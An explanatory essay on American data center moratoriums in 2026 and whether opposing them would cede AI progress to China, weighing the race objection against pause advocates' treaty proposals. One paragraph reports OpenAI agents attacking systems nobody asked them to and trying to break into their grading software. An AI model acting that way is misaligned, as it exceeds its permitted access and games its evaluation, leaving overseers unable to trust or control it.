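# Would opposing American data centers hand the AI race to China?

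## Data centers, the campaigns against them and the claim of a race with China

Data centers are buildings full of servers, and American companies are building many large ones to train or run artificial intelligence models. Hundreds of towns and counties, and one state, have responded with moratoriums, which legally halt the building or permitting of data centers for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Most supporters worry about electricity bills, water, noise or jobs. A much smaller group fears that advanced AI could escape human control and kill people on a vast scale, and its members disagree about whether to support the moratoriums. Some see a chance to slow a dangerous technology, while others expect a halt to help China gain on the United States or to push the computing into countries with authoritarian governments.

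### What the buildings do

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, and training sets their values. The chips run an example through the model, measure how far the output is from the target, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Frontier training, which produces the most capable new models, can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips or more for weeks or months. These chips must constantly exchange results, so developers put them in a small number of very large sites with fast internal connections.

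Inference means running a finished model for its users. Answering one chatbot question is a small job that a company can send to any building with free chips, so inference spreads easily over many sites. Training and inference still compete for chips, because much the same chips can do either and a developer with a fixed stock has to divide it between them. A new building that only serves customers may therefore free chips elsewhere for training. The boundary between the two has also blurred. In much present-day training, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, and producing those attempts is essentially inference.

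Compute, the computing capacity available for AI, requires chips, buildings and electricity, and a shortage of any one leaves the others idle. It matters to progress because a model's error tends to fall in a regular way as developers use more compute for training. Roughly, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. Developers also use compute for experiments, and the better methods they find get more out of the same chips. Progress therefore doesn't depend on compute alone, but a developer with less of it trains smaller models and tries fewer ideas.

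Companies and legislators measure data centers by the electricity they can draw. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Tom's Hardware, in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, put the capacity expected online in 2027 at 38 gigawatts. By May 2026, developers had asked New York's grid operator to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers, more than 8 of which joined the queue in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). Some of these data centers will never be built. One proposed project near Massena, in the north of the state, would use 635 megawatts in three structures, the smallest about twice the size of the nearest Walmart, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026).

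### Bans and pauses up to December 2026

Counts of local halts on data centers differ. At the end of June 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported more than 300 temporary or permanent bans since 2023. The vast majority dated from 2026, and the bans were concentrated in the Midwest and South. A month later, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Brookings, 2026) said only that at least 100 localities had approved one. On 7 October, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) reported moratoriums or bans in nearly 500 towns, cities and counties. The counts probably differ partly because some trackers include short pauses and others don't, but the number of halts clearly grew during 2026.

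Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, is a typical case. According to the Rockefeller Institute, more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting on 7 May to oppose a 300-megawatt project, and the board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium. Campaigners also fight individual projects without a general moratorium. *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (Brookings, 2026) cites the tracker Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects, worth $130 billion in planned construction, in the first three months of 2026. That was about as many as in all of 2025, though the figure combines blocked projects with those that were only delayed.

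On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures involving data centers and backed a restriction or a ban in all but one, as Trapnell reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centers. Some of the other measures were milder. Several of the seven in Illinois were advisory, and one in Wisconsin requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million.

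The Rockefeller Institute listed 14 states that had considered a moratorium on data centers by 8 June 2026, but in 12 of them the bill had not advanced past introduction. By late July, Brookings counted at least 15 states that had considered one. Virginia's proposal would cover data centers of 1 megawatt or more, while those in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin start at 100 megawatts.

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a data center moratorium. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped data centers rated above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026, though she supported a temporary moratorium and, according to the Rockefeller Institute, would have signed the bill if it had exempted a development already under way at a former mill in Jay.

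New York became the first state with a statewide data center moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order. The order is narrower than a bill the legislature passed on 4 June, which would have halted siting, building or opening data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year. Hochul did not sign the bill. An aide called it "complicated" and said the order was the fastest way to act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

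The order bars the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits to data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more until another agency has finished a study of their effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul has spoken of about a year, but the order sets no fixed deadline, as the law firm Foley & Lardner points out in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts data centers that mainly serve certain purposes, including manufacturing, medical care and education, and projects that already hold their state permits can go ahead. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, cautions in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) that the order is not a blanket ban, despite the headlines.

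By early August, most other states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but governors and state lawmakers remained hesitant to follow New York, Aton found in *Coming to a county near you* (2026). In New York, upstate residents and environmental advocates were pressing Hochul to sign the legislature's stricter bill, which had not yet reached her desk on 2 December, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

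### Why people who fear AI catastrophe have to take a side

Little of this opposition is about the end of the world. Hochul cited utility bills, water supply and noise to justify the order, as King reported in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Local Progress, an advocacy group that helps local officials resist the buildout, calls the buildout a corporate power grab in *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026) and lists strained water and energy supplies, higher bills, pollution and tax breaks. Some opponents do worry about AI itself. Brookings mentions fears that it will take jobs and that large technology companies are gaining too much power over human affairs. Those fears are still different from a fear of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field.

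Few people have that fear. *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, published by Understanding AI, describes a march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026 called "Stop the AI Race", the largest AI safety protest in American history up to then. About 200 people came, compared with about 25 at earlier protests. In September 2025, hundreds of people attended a planning meeting about a single proposed data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. More than a hundred people spoke, the meeting ran past two in the morning, and the developer later withdrew the project.

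Campaigns against data centers appeal to AI safety advocates because local boards, which have no say over algorithms, can refuse the enormous buildings that frontier training needs. These advocates have spent years trying to persuade AI companies and officials, with modest results, and now find a movement that has members in most states and wins votes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to join the two causes with a bill to halt data center construction nationally until Congress passes AI legislation. Understanding AI suggests that such a halt would give local opponents a reprieve and safety advocates something to bargain with.

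The alliance is still awkward. Some safety advocates think the complaints about water are greatly exaggerated, and would have to campaign alongside people making a claim they do not believe. Some people on the left regard talk of extinction as advertising for the AI industry. A campaign that has kept a data center out of its own township may also lose interest in opposing the next one elsewhere. Understanding AI notes that a developer that withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar project a hundred miles north.

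More important for the argument about China, the safety protesters had mostly asked for a conditional pause. Michaël Trazzi, who organized the San Francisco march, had earlier gone on hunger strike outside the offices of Google DeepMind to demand a promise to stop releasing models if every other company agreed to stop too. That condition addresses the worry about rivals. A county's ban on data centers, however, binds builders in that county whatever anyone else does, and a national moratorium conditional only on an act of Congress would bind American builders whatever China did. Someone who was comfortable asking for a conditional pause may reasonably hesitate to support such a ban or moratorium.

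### "China wins"

The race objection is the argument that constraining American data centers gives ground in AI to China or to authoritarian host countries, meaning undemocratic countries that have data centers on their territory, whoever owns them. The argument is common in American politics, and politicians raised it within a day of New York's order. *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings* (Bennett, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the pause "backwards" and that Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, warned that "China wins". Brookings reports that members of Congress from both parties who reject a slowdown cite the fear of ceding AI development to China. Some people attribute the opposition to data centers to Chinese propaganda, but Brookings says this overlooks a genuine public concern.

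President Trump also called the order a "terrible decision" and demanded that Hochul reverse it at once, but she refused within hours, as Stan recounts in *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'* (2026). Trump said the pause would send jobs and tax revenue elsewhere, King wrote in *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026). That complaint is in tension with Fetterman's warning. If a data center planned for Genesee County is built in Ohio instead, New York loses the tax revenue, but the United States loses no compute, only perhaps some time. China would gain from the pause only if the data center were built abroad, delayed long enough to matter, or never built.

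Wright and Fetterman were defending the industry's growth. The objection is harder to dismiss when it comes from people who want AI to slow down but think opposing data centers is the wrong way to do it. Whether they are right depends on several separate questions. How much compute would the campaigns remove, given that tens of gigawatts are due online in a single year, and would the loss fall on frontier training or on inference? Would the blocked capacity be built instead in the next county, in another state, or under an authoritarian government? What does the American lead depend on besides the gap in compute, and is China racing toward the same goal? If the United States slows, would China overtake it, or would China also slow because it had less to copy?

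The remaining questions are more about politics and values than engineering. Pause advocates believe that American restraint can help bring about limits that bind both countries, while their critics expect China's government to use the time to catch up. Proof that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead would not settle the argument, because someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whichever country built it, would still have to ask whether losing the lead is worse than continuing to race.

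## The case that blocking American data centers helps China

People who hold the race objection because they fear losing control of AI would welcome slower progress if everyone slowed. They object to a measure that binds only the country they would rather see ahead. As a series of premises, their argument looks like this:

1. Successful opposition to data centers reduces or delays the compute available to American AI developers.
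2. Rivals, above all China, do not slow down in response.
3. The American lead therefore shrinks, or companies build the blocked capacity abroad, some of it in authoritarian host countries.
4. A longer American lead, with the data centers on American soil, makes it likelier that the world survives the arrival of superintelligence in good shape.
5. Opposition to American data centers therefore raises the total risk.

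A lead here means the number of months one country is behind the other while both keep advancing. The last line doesn't quite follow from the first four, which show only that opposition has a downside. Total risk rises only if that downside outweighs whatever safety the world gains when American developers have less compute. An opponent of data centers could accept the first four premises and still think the delay is worthwhile.

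Much of the current argument comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected single training sites to cost as much as a trillion dollars by the end of the decade and wanted companies to build them in the United States. Gulf monarchies offered quick permits and plentiful power, but he feared that a dictatorship with the chips on its territory could steal the models or seize the site. Because he also took the danger of uncontrolled superintelligence seriously, he wanted the United States to have a large enough lead to give up part of it for safety work when the danger was greatest.

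### From a refused permit to a smaller lead

The first three premises connect a town board's vote to the balance between the United States and China through compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and expects it to matter more as AI improves. Models now do a growing share of AI research, so a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and more of their experiments at once. On this view, a town that refuses a data center slightly reduces the number of artificial researchers the country can run in the future.

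Parrack uses the nine-to-one figure to argue that the United States has room to slow down, but the argument concerns companies that slow their own development and keep their chips. Those companies can restart a paused training run quickly if China starts to catch up, while a country that has not built the data centers may need years to build them. Someone who agrees with Parrack could therefore support a slowdown and still oppose a moratorium.

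Chips may matter more than data centers. Chhabra (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The United States restricts that access through export controls, its rules on which countries and firms may buy advanced AI chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for strong controls in a Wall Street Journal article, but Amodei (2025) also wanted "proactive development efforts" at home. Under that strategy, export controls limit China's compute while construction increases America's, and a moratorium on new data centers would hinder that construction.

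The second premise depends on incentives. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI even if every company in the democracies stopped, because the technology is worth too much to them economically and militarily. He also sees no way to enforce a promise to give it up.

Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, applied the third premise to the Sanders moratorium in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Purser shares many of the senator's concerns about AI but expects that companies would keep building data centers in friendlier places, including the Gulf, and that the United States would lose the leverage of having them at home. Data centers need only land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and Purser thinks governments can restrict few of these apart from the most advanced chips. The bill would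 try to keep construction from moving abroad by restricting exports of computing infrastructure to countries without comparable AI rules. Purser objects that the required rules include American labor and environmental priorities that have little to do with AI safety, and that pressing them on unwilling partners would waste a narrow lead.

### Why a lead might make everyone safer

The fourth premise is the least obvious of the five, because a lead in a dangerous technology could simply mean reaching the danger first. Its defenders give several reasons, which do not all support the same policy.

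The most important benefit of a lead is time. At some point, models may become capable enough that a failure to control them would be irreversible. A developer well ahead of everyone else could stop just short of that point, study its models, fix what it finds and continue before anyone overtakes it, but a lead of three weeks would be too short for this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the timing of such a delay matters as well as its length. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

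His company, Anthropic, provided a small example when it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It did so mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

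The same reasoning makes a moratorium look like a poor way to use a lead. Suppose the United States were nine months ahead and a moratorium set its developers back three months. That would leave six months of the lead for a deliberate pause near the critical point, and the moratorium would not have required anyone to do safety work during the three months lost. Purser asks what Congress would do with the time gained, and would rather Congress fund an AI safety institute with the power to test the most capable models.

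The strength of this reason depends on how much time safety requires. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could cover. He therefore wants an early pause and an international deal (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). But if negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible "without losing to China".

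A second reason is that a lead could give the United States bargaining power. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology because it is so valuable to each. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that this would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Presumably a government that is far behind has less hope of winning the race and more to gain from a deal, but it might also become desperate. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing could move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI, if it believed American companies were close to a lasting advantage.

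Another worry is theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without the cost of training it, so a year's lead could disappear in a day. Defenders of the race objection would rather keep the weights where American law applies and no foreign government controls the land, power supply or guards. This is a good reason to build data centers at home instead of abroad, but not to build more of them, because a data center that is never built holds no weights to steal. Location also does little to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic blames distillation and evasion of the export controls for how closely Chinese developers follow American ones.

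The remaining reason is that outsiders have a better chance of learning about AI failures and forcing a response in a country with a free press and an accountable government. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that graded them. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation, and Amodei cited the incident as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. A Chinese company could probably hide a similar failure more easily.

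Amodei also fears what China's government would do with AI that worked as intended. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and warns that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. A country might have the best model but trail in factories, drones or cyber defense. Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control and his assumption, when discussing China, that it will obey the Chinese state. The contradiction is less severe if Amodei is simply unsure which will happen, but fear of a Chinese victory is still a reason to build AI faster, while fear of uncontrolled AI is a reason to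 delay it everywhere.

### Against the ban, for a treaty

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium bill on 25 March 2026. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Some people who shared Sanders' fear of superintelligence had opposed the plan when he first suggested it. The most interesting version of their case calls for a much stricter measure than a halt on construction, an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. Each side would verify the other's compliance through international monitoring of the compute in data centers, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material.

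By that standard a moratorium does too little. Existing data centers would keep running. Developers would spend their money on better methods for the chips they had and on power supplies for when construction resumed, so a year-long freeze might delay the most capable models by only months. China would not slow down. Proponents also argue that if someone is going to build powerful AI, it should be companies with alignment researchers in a democracy.

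These claims are in tension. If a year without construction would delay American developers by only a few months, China would also gain only a few months. The more confident a critic is that the ban would be ineffective, the less they should worry that it would be a disaster for the American lead. A critic could consistently make the milder claim that the ban might buy too little time to help with safety, yet still use up a few months of that lead that would have been valuable later.

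A separate objection is that a moratorium could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If researchers kept improving their methods while construction was paused, they would be able to apply all of those improvements with far more compute once new data centers opened. Models might then advance faster than anyone could study them.

These critics may be more worried about the political effects. If the moratorium led voters to see AI safety as a left-wing environmental cause, Congress might reject better-designed limits on compute later, and a treaty would become harder to ratify. But the critics allow that they could be wrong, since a halt of six to twelve months might leave the biggest decisions to whoever wins the presidency in 2028, and even a failed bill could start a discussion in Washington about a pause.

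### What Amodei and Hassabis have said

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He thought the whole world, including China, had to stop, but that only the signatories would. He also worried that chips and data centers would keep improving during a pause and make the technology more dangerous once it ended. A halt on data centers would at least hold back some of that hardware.

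Hassabis and Amodei both run companies that need a great deal of compute, so they have a commercial interest in rejecting limits that apply only to American companies. Yet both have said they would like the technology to arrive more slowly. On stage together at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said AI as capable as humans might be five to ten years away, and that a slightly slower pace could be good but "would require some coordination". Amodei thought it could take as little as one or two years, and said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. He replied that he couldn't, "because we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and that an agreement to slow together would be very hard to enforce. He added that if the United States stopped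 selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

During the same week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world would join. "I think so," he said, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In July he made a more definite proposal. According to Semafor's summary, companies would share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, and the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. The industry would pay for the body, and it would answer to the US government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis also warned that dangerous capabilities could be available within 18 months in open-source models that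 no government could control.

In September, Amodei went further and wrote that developers must slow down. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Bauschard reports that Amodei also said democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

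A week later he sounded more open to a pause, if it was global. On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should not pause unless China did too, and that the chances of China joining were "very low" but "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a different kind of global slowdown was more realistic, in which democracies would adopt their own controls, including security and export measures that constrain China, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power.

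Amodei and Hassabis object to one country slowing down without a promise from the other. They leave room for limits that each country accepts on condition that the other keeps them. Their statements were also about pausing AI development, so applying their reasoning to a ban on data center construction requires a further inference. Taken literally, Amodei's limit would even permit a moratorium that delayed American developers by less than their lead. When Amodei discussed the campaigns in June, he said little about China. He called hostility to data centers "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties" and said AI companies should absorb the increases in electricity prices.

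### The industry's version

Industry groups and their allies make a similar-sounding argument for a different purpose. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, makes it most bluntly in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026): "A moratorium does not pause AI. It pauses American AI." Reusing Sanders's phrase, Leamer says the real existential threat is an authoritarian regime that outbuilds the United States. He adds that China would gladly absorb every megawatt that Virginia or Texas fails to build. That last claim is poor reasoning, because China can build in Inner Mongolia whether or not Virginia issues a permit. The megawatts do not move to China, although China does gain in relative terms when the United States builds less.

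The industry often raises China as one of several objections to blocking data centers. R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* warns of lost investment, jobs and tax revenue, worse digital services for New Yorkers, and the danger of falling behind. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "impairs our global competitiveness" and would risk rationing access to digital services. Most of these objections do not depend on competition with China.

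The two versions of the argument differ over what a lead is for. Amodei wants one so that American developers can give some of it up without falling behind. Leamer and R Street treat any lost ground as a defeat, and that reasoning could be used against safety testing and ordinary regulation as easily as against a moratorium. Days after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) accused him of helping China, the same charge that others make against opponents of data centers.

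### Facts and values in the premises

The first three premises are empirical. They depend on whether campaigners remove a significant amount of compute and whether companies rebuild it elsewhere. The second is harder to check because it is a forecast about the Chinese government. The third also depends on how closely the American lead follows compute, since a lead that came mostly from better methods would survive a shortage of data centers for some time.

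The fourth premise mixes facts with values. Whether developers would use a lead for safety work and whether a larger lead would make China more willing to negotiate are questions of fact. How bad it would be if an authoritarian government dominated the world with AI that stayed under its control is a value judgment. People who agree on every forecast can disagree about that, especially when comparing it with human extinction.

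The fifth premise requires estimating how much a moratorium would change the probability of each outcome and deciding how much worse one outcome is than another. Someone who regards permanent dictatorship as nearly as bad as extinction will give up little of the American lead for a small reduction in the risk of losing control of AI, while someone who thinks people could eventually recover from a dictatorship will give up more.

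## The case that American restraint can lead to limits on both countries

Most pause advocates agree with Amodei and Hassabis that the United States should not stop for long while China carries on. PauseAI, a volunteer group that lobbies governments and organizes protests, writes in its *FAQ* that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and that China would have to sign too. The group expects China to be interested because a government so intent on control has more reason than most to fear a technology it cannot control. It also points out that China was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Its remaining evidence, that China kept chatbots off the market until September 2023, is weaker because strict rules about chatbots don't show that the Chinese government would stop training more capable models.

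Critics of an AI pause often miss that its supporters want China to pause too. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, Scott Alexander has a supporter repeatedly propose talks with China while an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause unilaterally. Alexander says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, who wants enough major powers to "express willingness to halt the suicide race, worldwide" that no country loses by agreeing to stop. He also quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

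Alexander's claim is a little too strong. PauseAI (2024) wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and singled out the United States and California. It also wrote that nobody can expect a country to risk its competitive advantage for long if others don't pause, which is why it wants a treaty. So PauseAI doesn't want a permanent American halt, but critics who worry about America going first have understood the proposal correctly.

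An American moratorium on data centers would slow the United States without waiting for China to do the same. Pause advocates who support one must therefore also argue that slowing unilaterally makes reciprocal limits more likely, meaning limits that each country accepts on condition that the other keeps them. Advocates give several versions of this argument and often don't distinguish between them, although they rest on different assumptions.

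### Four ways that going first might help

**Signaling.** A government that asks its rival to give something up is more believable if it has already given something up itself. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved toward this view in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His team had just published a plan that began with a deal between the United States and China. He now thought it might have been better for the United States to regulate AI at home, see what China did, and seek a deal if China raced ahead. He said that insisting on a deal first concedes that Americans won't want to regulate AI unless China does, when many already want strict rules whatever other countries do.

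For the signal to work, China's leaders have to interpret American restraint as fear of AI. They learn very little from restraint that has another obvious explanation. A Chinese official could reasonably attribute New York's order to New Yorkers' dislike of high utility bills. The Sanders bill is a clearer signal because it gives the safety of humanity as a reason, but if it fails, it mainly shows that most of Congress disagrees with it. At least some people in China would be receptive to the right signal. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, collects Chinese statements of concern. The AI researcher Yi Zeng, for example, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

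China may be racing partly because it fears what the United States would do with superintelligence, and an American slowdown would presumably reduce that fear. Kokotajlo thinks people outside the United States should be "terrified" of America getting there first under present conditions, and that letting other countries catch up would make them less likely to risk a war to avoid being left powerless. This argument holds only if China's leaders are racing mainly out of fear. If they want the technology for growth and military power regardless, a smaller American lead would just improve their chances of getting it first.

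A more awkward problem is that fear may also be what leads China to negotiate. Kokotajlo says its leaders might eventually want a deal if they came to believe that AI could escape human control, or realized that America's advantage in compute would keep them behind. He suspects that they currently take loss of control lightly and think time is on their side. An American construction halt would not change their belief that time is on their side, and might strengthen it. *A short summary of AI 2040*, a digest of the AI Futures Project's plan, likewise says that a treaty would be harder to establish if America lost its lead. Reassurance therefore looks like the weakest of these arguments for a moratorium, unless China's leaders already fear the technology itself.

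**Time.** American restraint could allow more time to negotiate limits and to build the equipment to check that nobody is cheating, both of which take months or years. Kokotajlo disputes the race objection directly, arguing that slowing American AI may be the most effective way to slow Chinese AI because much of China's progress is "parasitic" on America's. Chinese developers can see which products succeed, pick up leaked or stolen methods, and train on the answers of American models. He suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which he thinks now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50% and let China catch up only a little, though he warns that he hasn't worked it out in detail.

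The argument holds only if China depends on copying as heavily as Kokotajlo supposes and someone uses the pause to negotiate limits with China. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the moratorium would give democracy "a chance to catch up", which means time for Congress to legislate, and a halt on construction wouldn't by itself start negotiations with Beijing. The pause might also be too short. Researchers at MIRI estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while Alexander estimates that preparing the monitoring technology would take one to two years. On those estimates, if the United States paused alone before that work began, the Chinese company would catch up before the technology was ready.

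**A domestic constituency.** The Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so an international agreement needs broad support at home. PauseAI's fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, argues that the capacity to turn a sudden opportunity into political change "has to exist before the window opens". Kokotajlo's war games, in which participants act out the race to superintelligence, illustrate the risk of waiting. His team has run about 100 of them, and in a fair number the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue.

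Campaigns against data centers could supply the organizers and voters that PauseAI lacks. PauseAI warned that its funding would last only until October 2026. But the people who filled a town hall to complain about noise would also have to support an arms control treaty. The critics who want a treaty without a construction ban also fear that the alliance would make AI safety look partisan. Building a constituency does have an advantage over the other three approaches, because it doesn't require China to notice anything. Even if a campaign lost every vote on a moratorium, it could leave behind people who would write to their senators about a treaty.

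### A ban on large training runs

Pause advocates have asked for a treaty, and some have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most restrictive design. The United States and China would lead a coalition, open to all countries, that stops AI from advancing toward superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely.

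The draft's main limit is on training compute, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the 10^24 maximum to train, and an open model from OpenAI took about five times. PauseAI proposes a maximum ten times higher, at 10^25. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods get a more capable model out of the same compute each year. For the same reason, they would prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to help detect it. People could keep using today's models.

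To enforce the limit, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. They could also demand challenge inspections, which are visits to sites another country finds suspicious. Members would then move the chips into monitored facilities and track each new one from the factory. Countries that stayed outside would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if it had to.

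The restrictions would be phased in on an open-ended timetable and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", gives up some benefits of better models, risks exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is more dangerous. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

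People who fear Chinese dominance will find that concession hard to accept, but the draft gives up the lead in exchange for a Chinese halt, which is very different from losing it to a moratorium. Scher and colleagues also offer little support for America stopping alone. The six-month estimate is theirs, and they think even a joint American and Chinese halt would gain only a couple of years unless other countries also had to comply.

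### Plan A

The other design allows AI to keep advancing under supervision. *AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. It puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

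In the story, an American president proposes the deal near the end of the 2020s, when AI is close to automating its own research. Both countries declare their compute, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiators work out the rules. Training then resumes in inspected data centers. Frontier developers have to publish their research methods, but they keep their model weights secret. A ceiling limits how capable the models can be, and the two countries raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at models about as good as the best human experts and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. If that work succeeds, superintelligence follows in about 2040, and if it doesn't, the pause can continue.

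MIRI's researchers propose a full stop. The AI Futures Project expects any agreement to break down eventually, and hidden projects become more dangerous the longer it lasts, so it wants alignment research to make as much progress as possible before then. It considers a full stop, which it calls Plan S, a serious alternative that would suit a more stable agreement.

Plan A's limits on hardware are loose by comparison. Each year, the countries would let total compute grow at most fourfold, and the American limit in 2032 would equal 5 billion H100s, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that costs about $40,000, and far fewer than 5 billion exist today. These caps, which would also cover robots, would likely be the hardest part to negotiate, according to the same commentary, because no obvious formula suits both countries. For instance, the United States would probably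 object to limits based on what each country had when it signed.

The new compute would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Suppose superintelligence was a year away when the countries signed. Kokotajlo thinks that four years later they might be able to reach it in a month, using everything they had built since. Plan A therefore makes the new data centers easy to destroy. Each country's chips would need regular codes from the other country to keep working. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. The rival could then seize them without attacking the owner's territory, and the owner would presumably destroy the chips before losing them.

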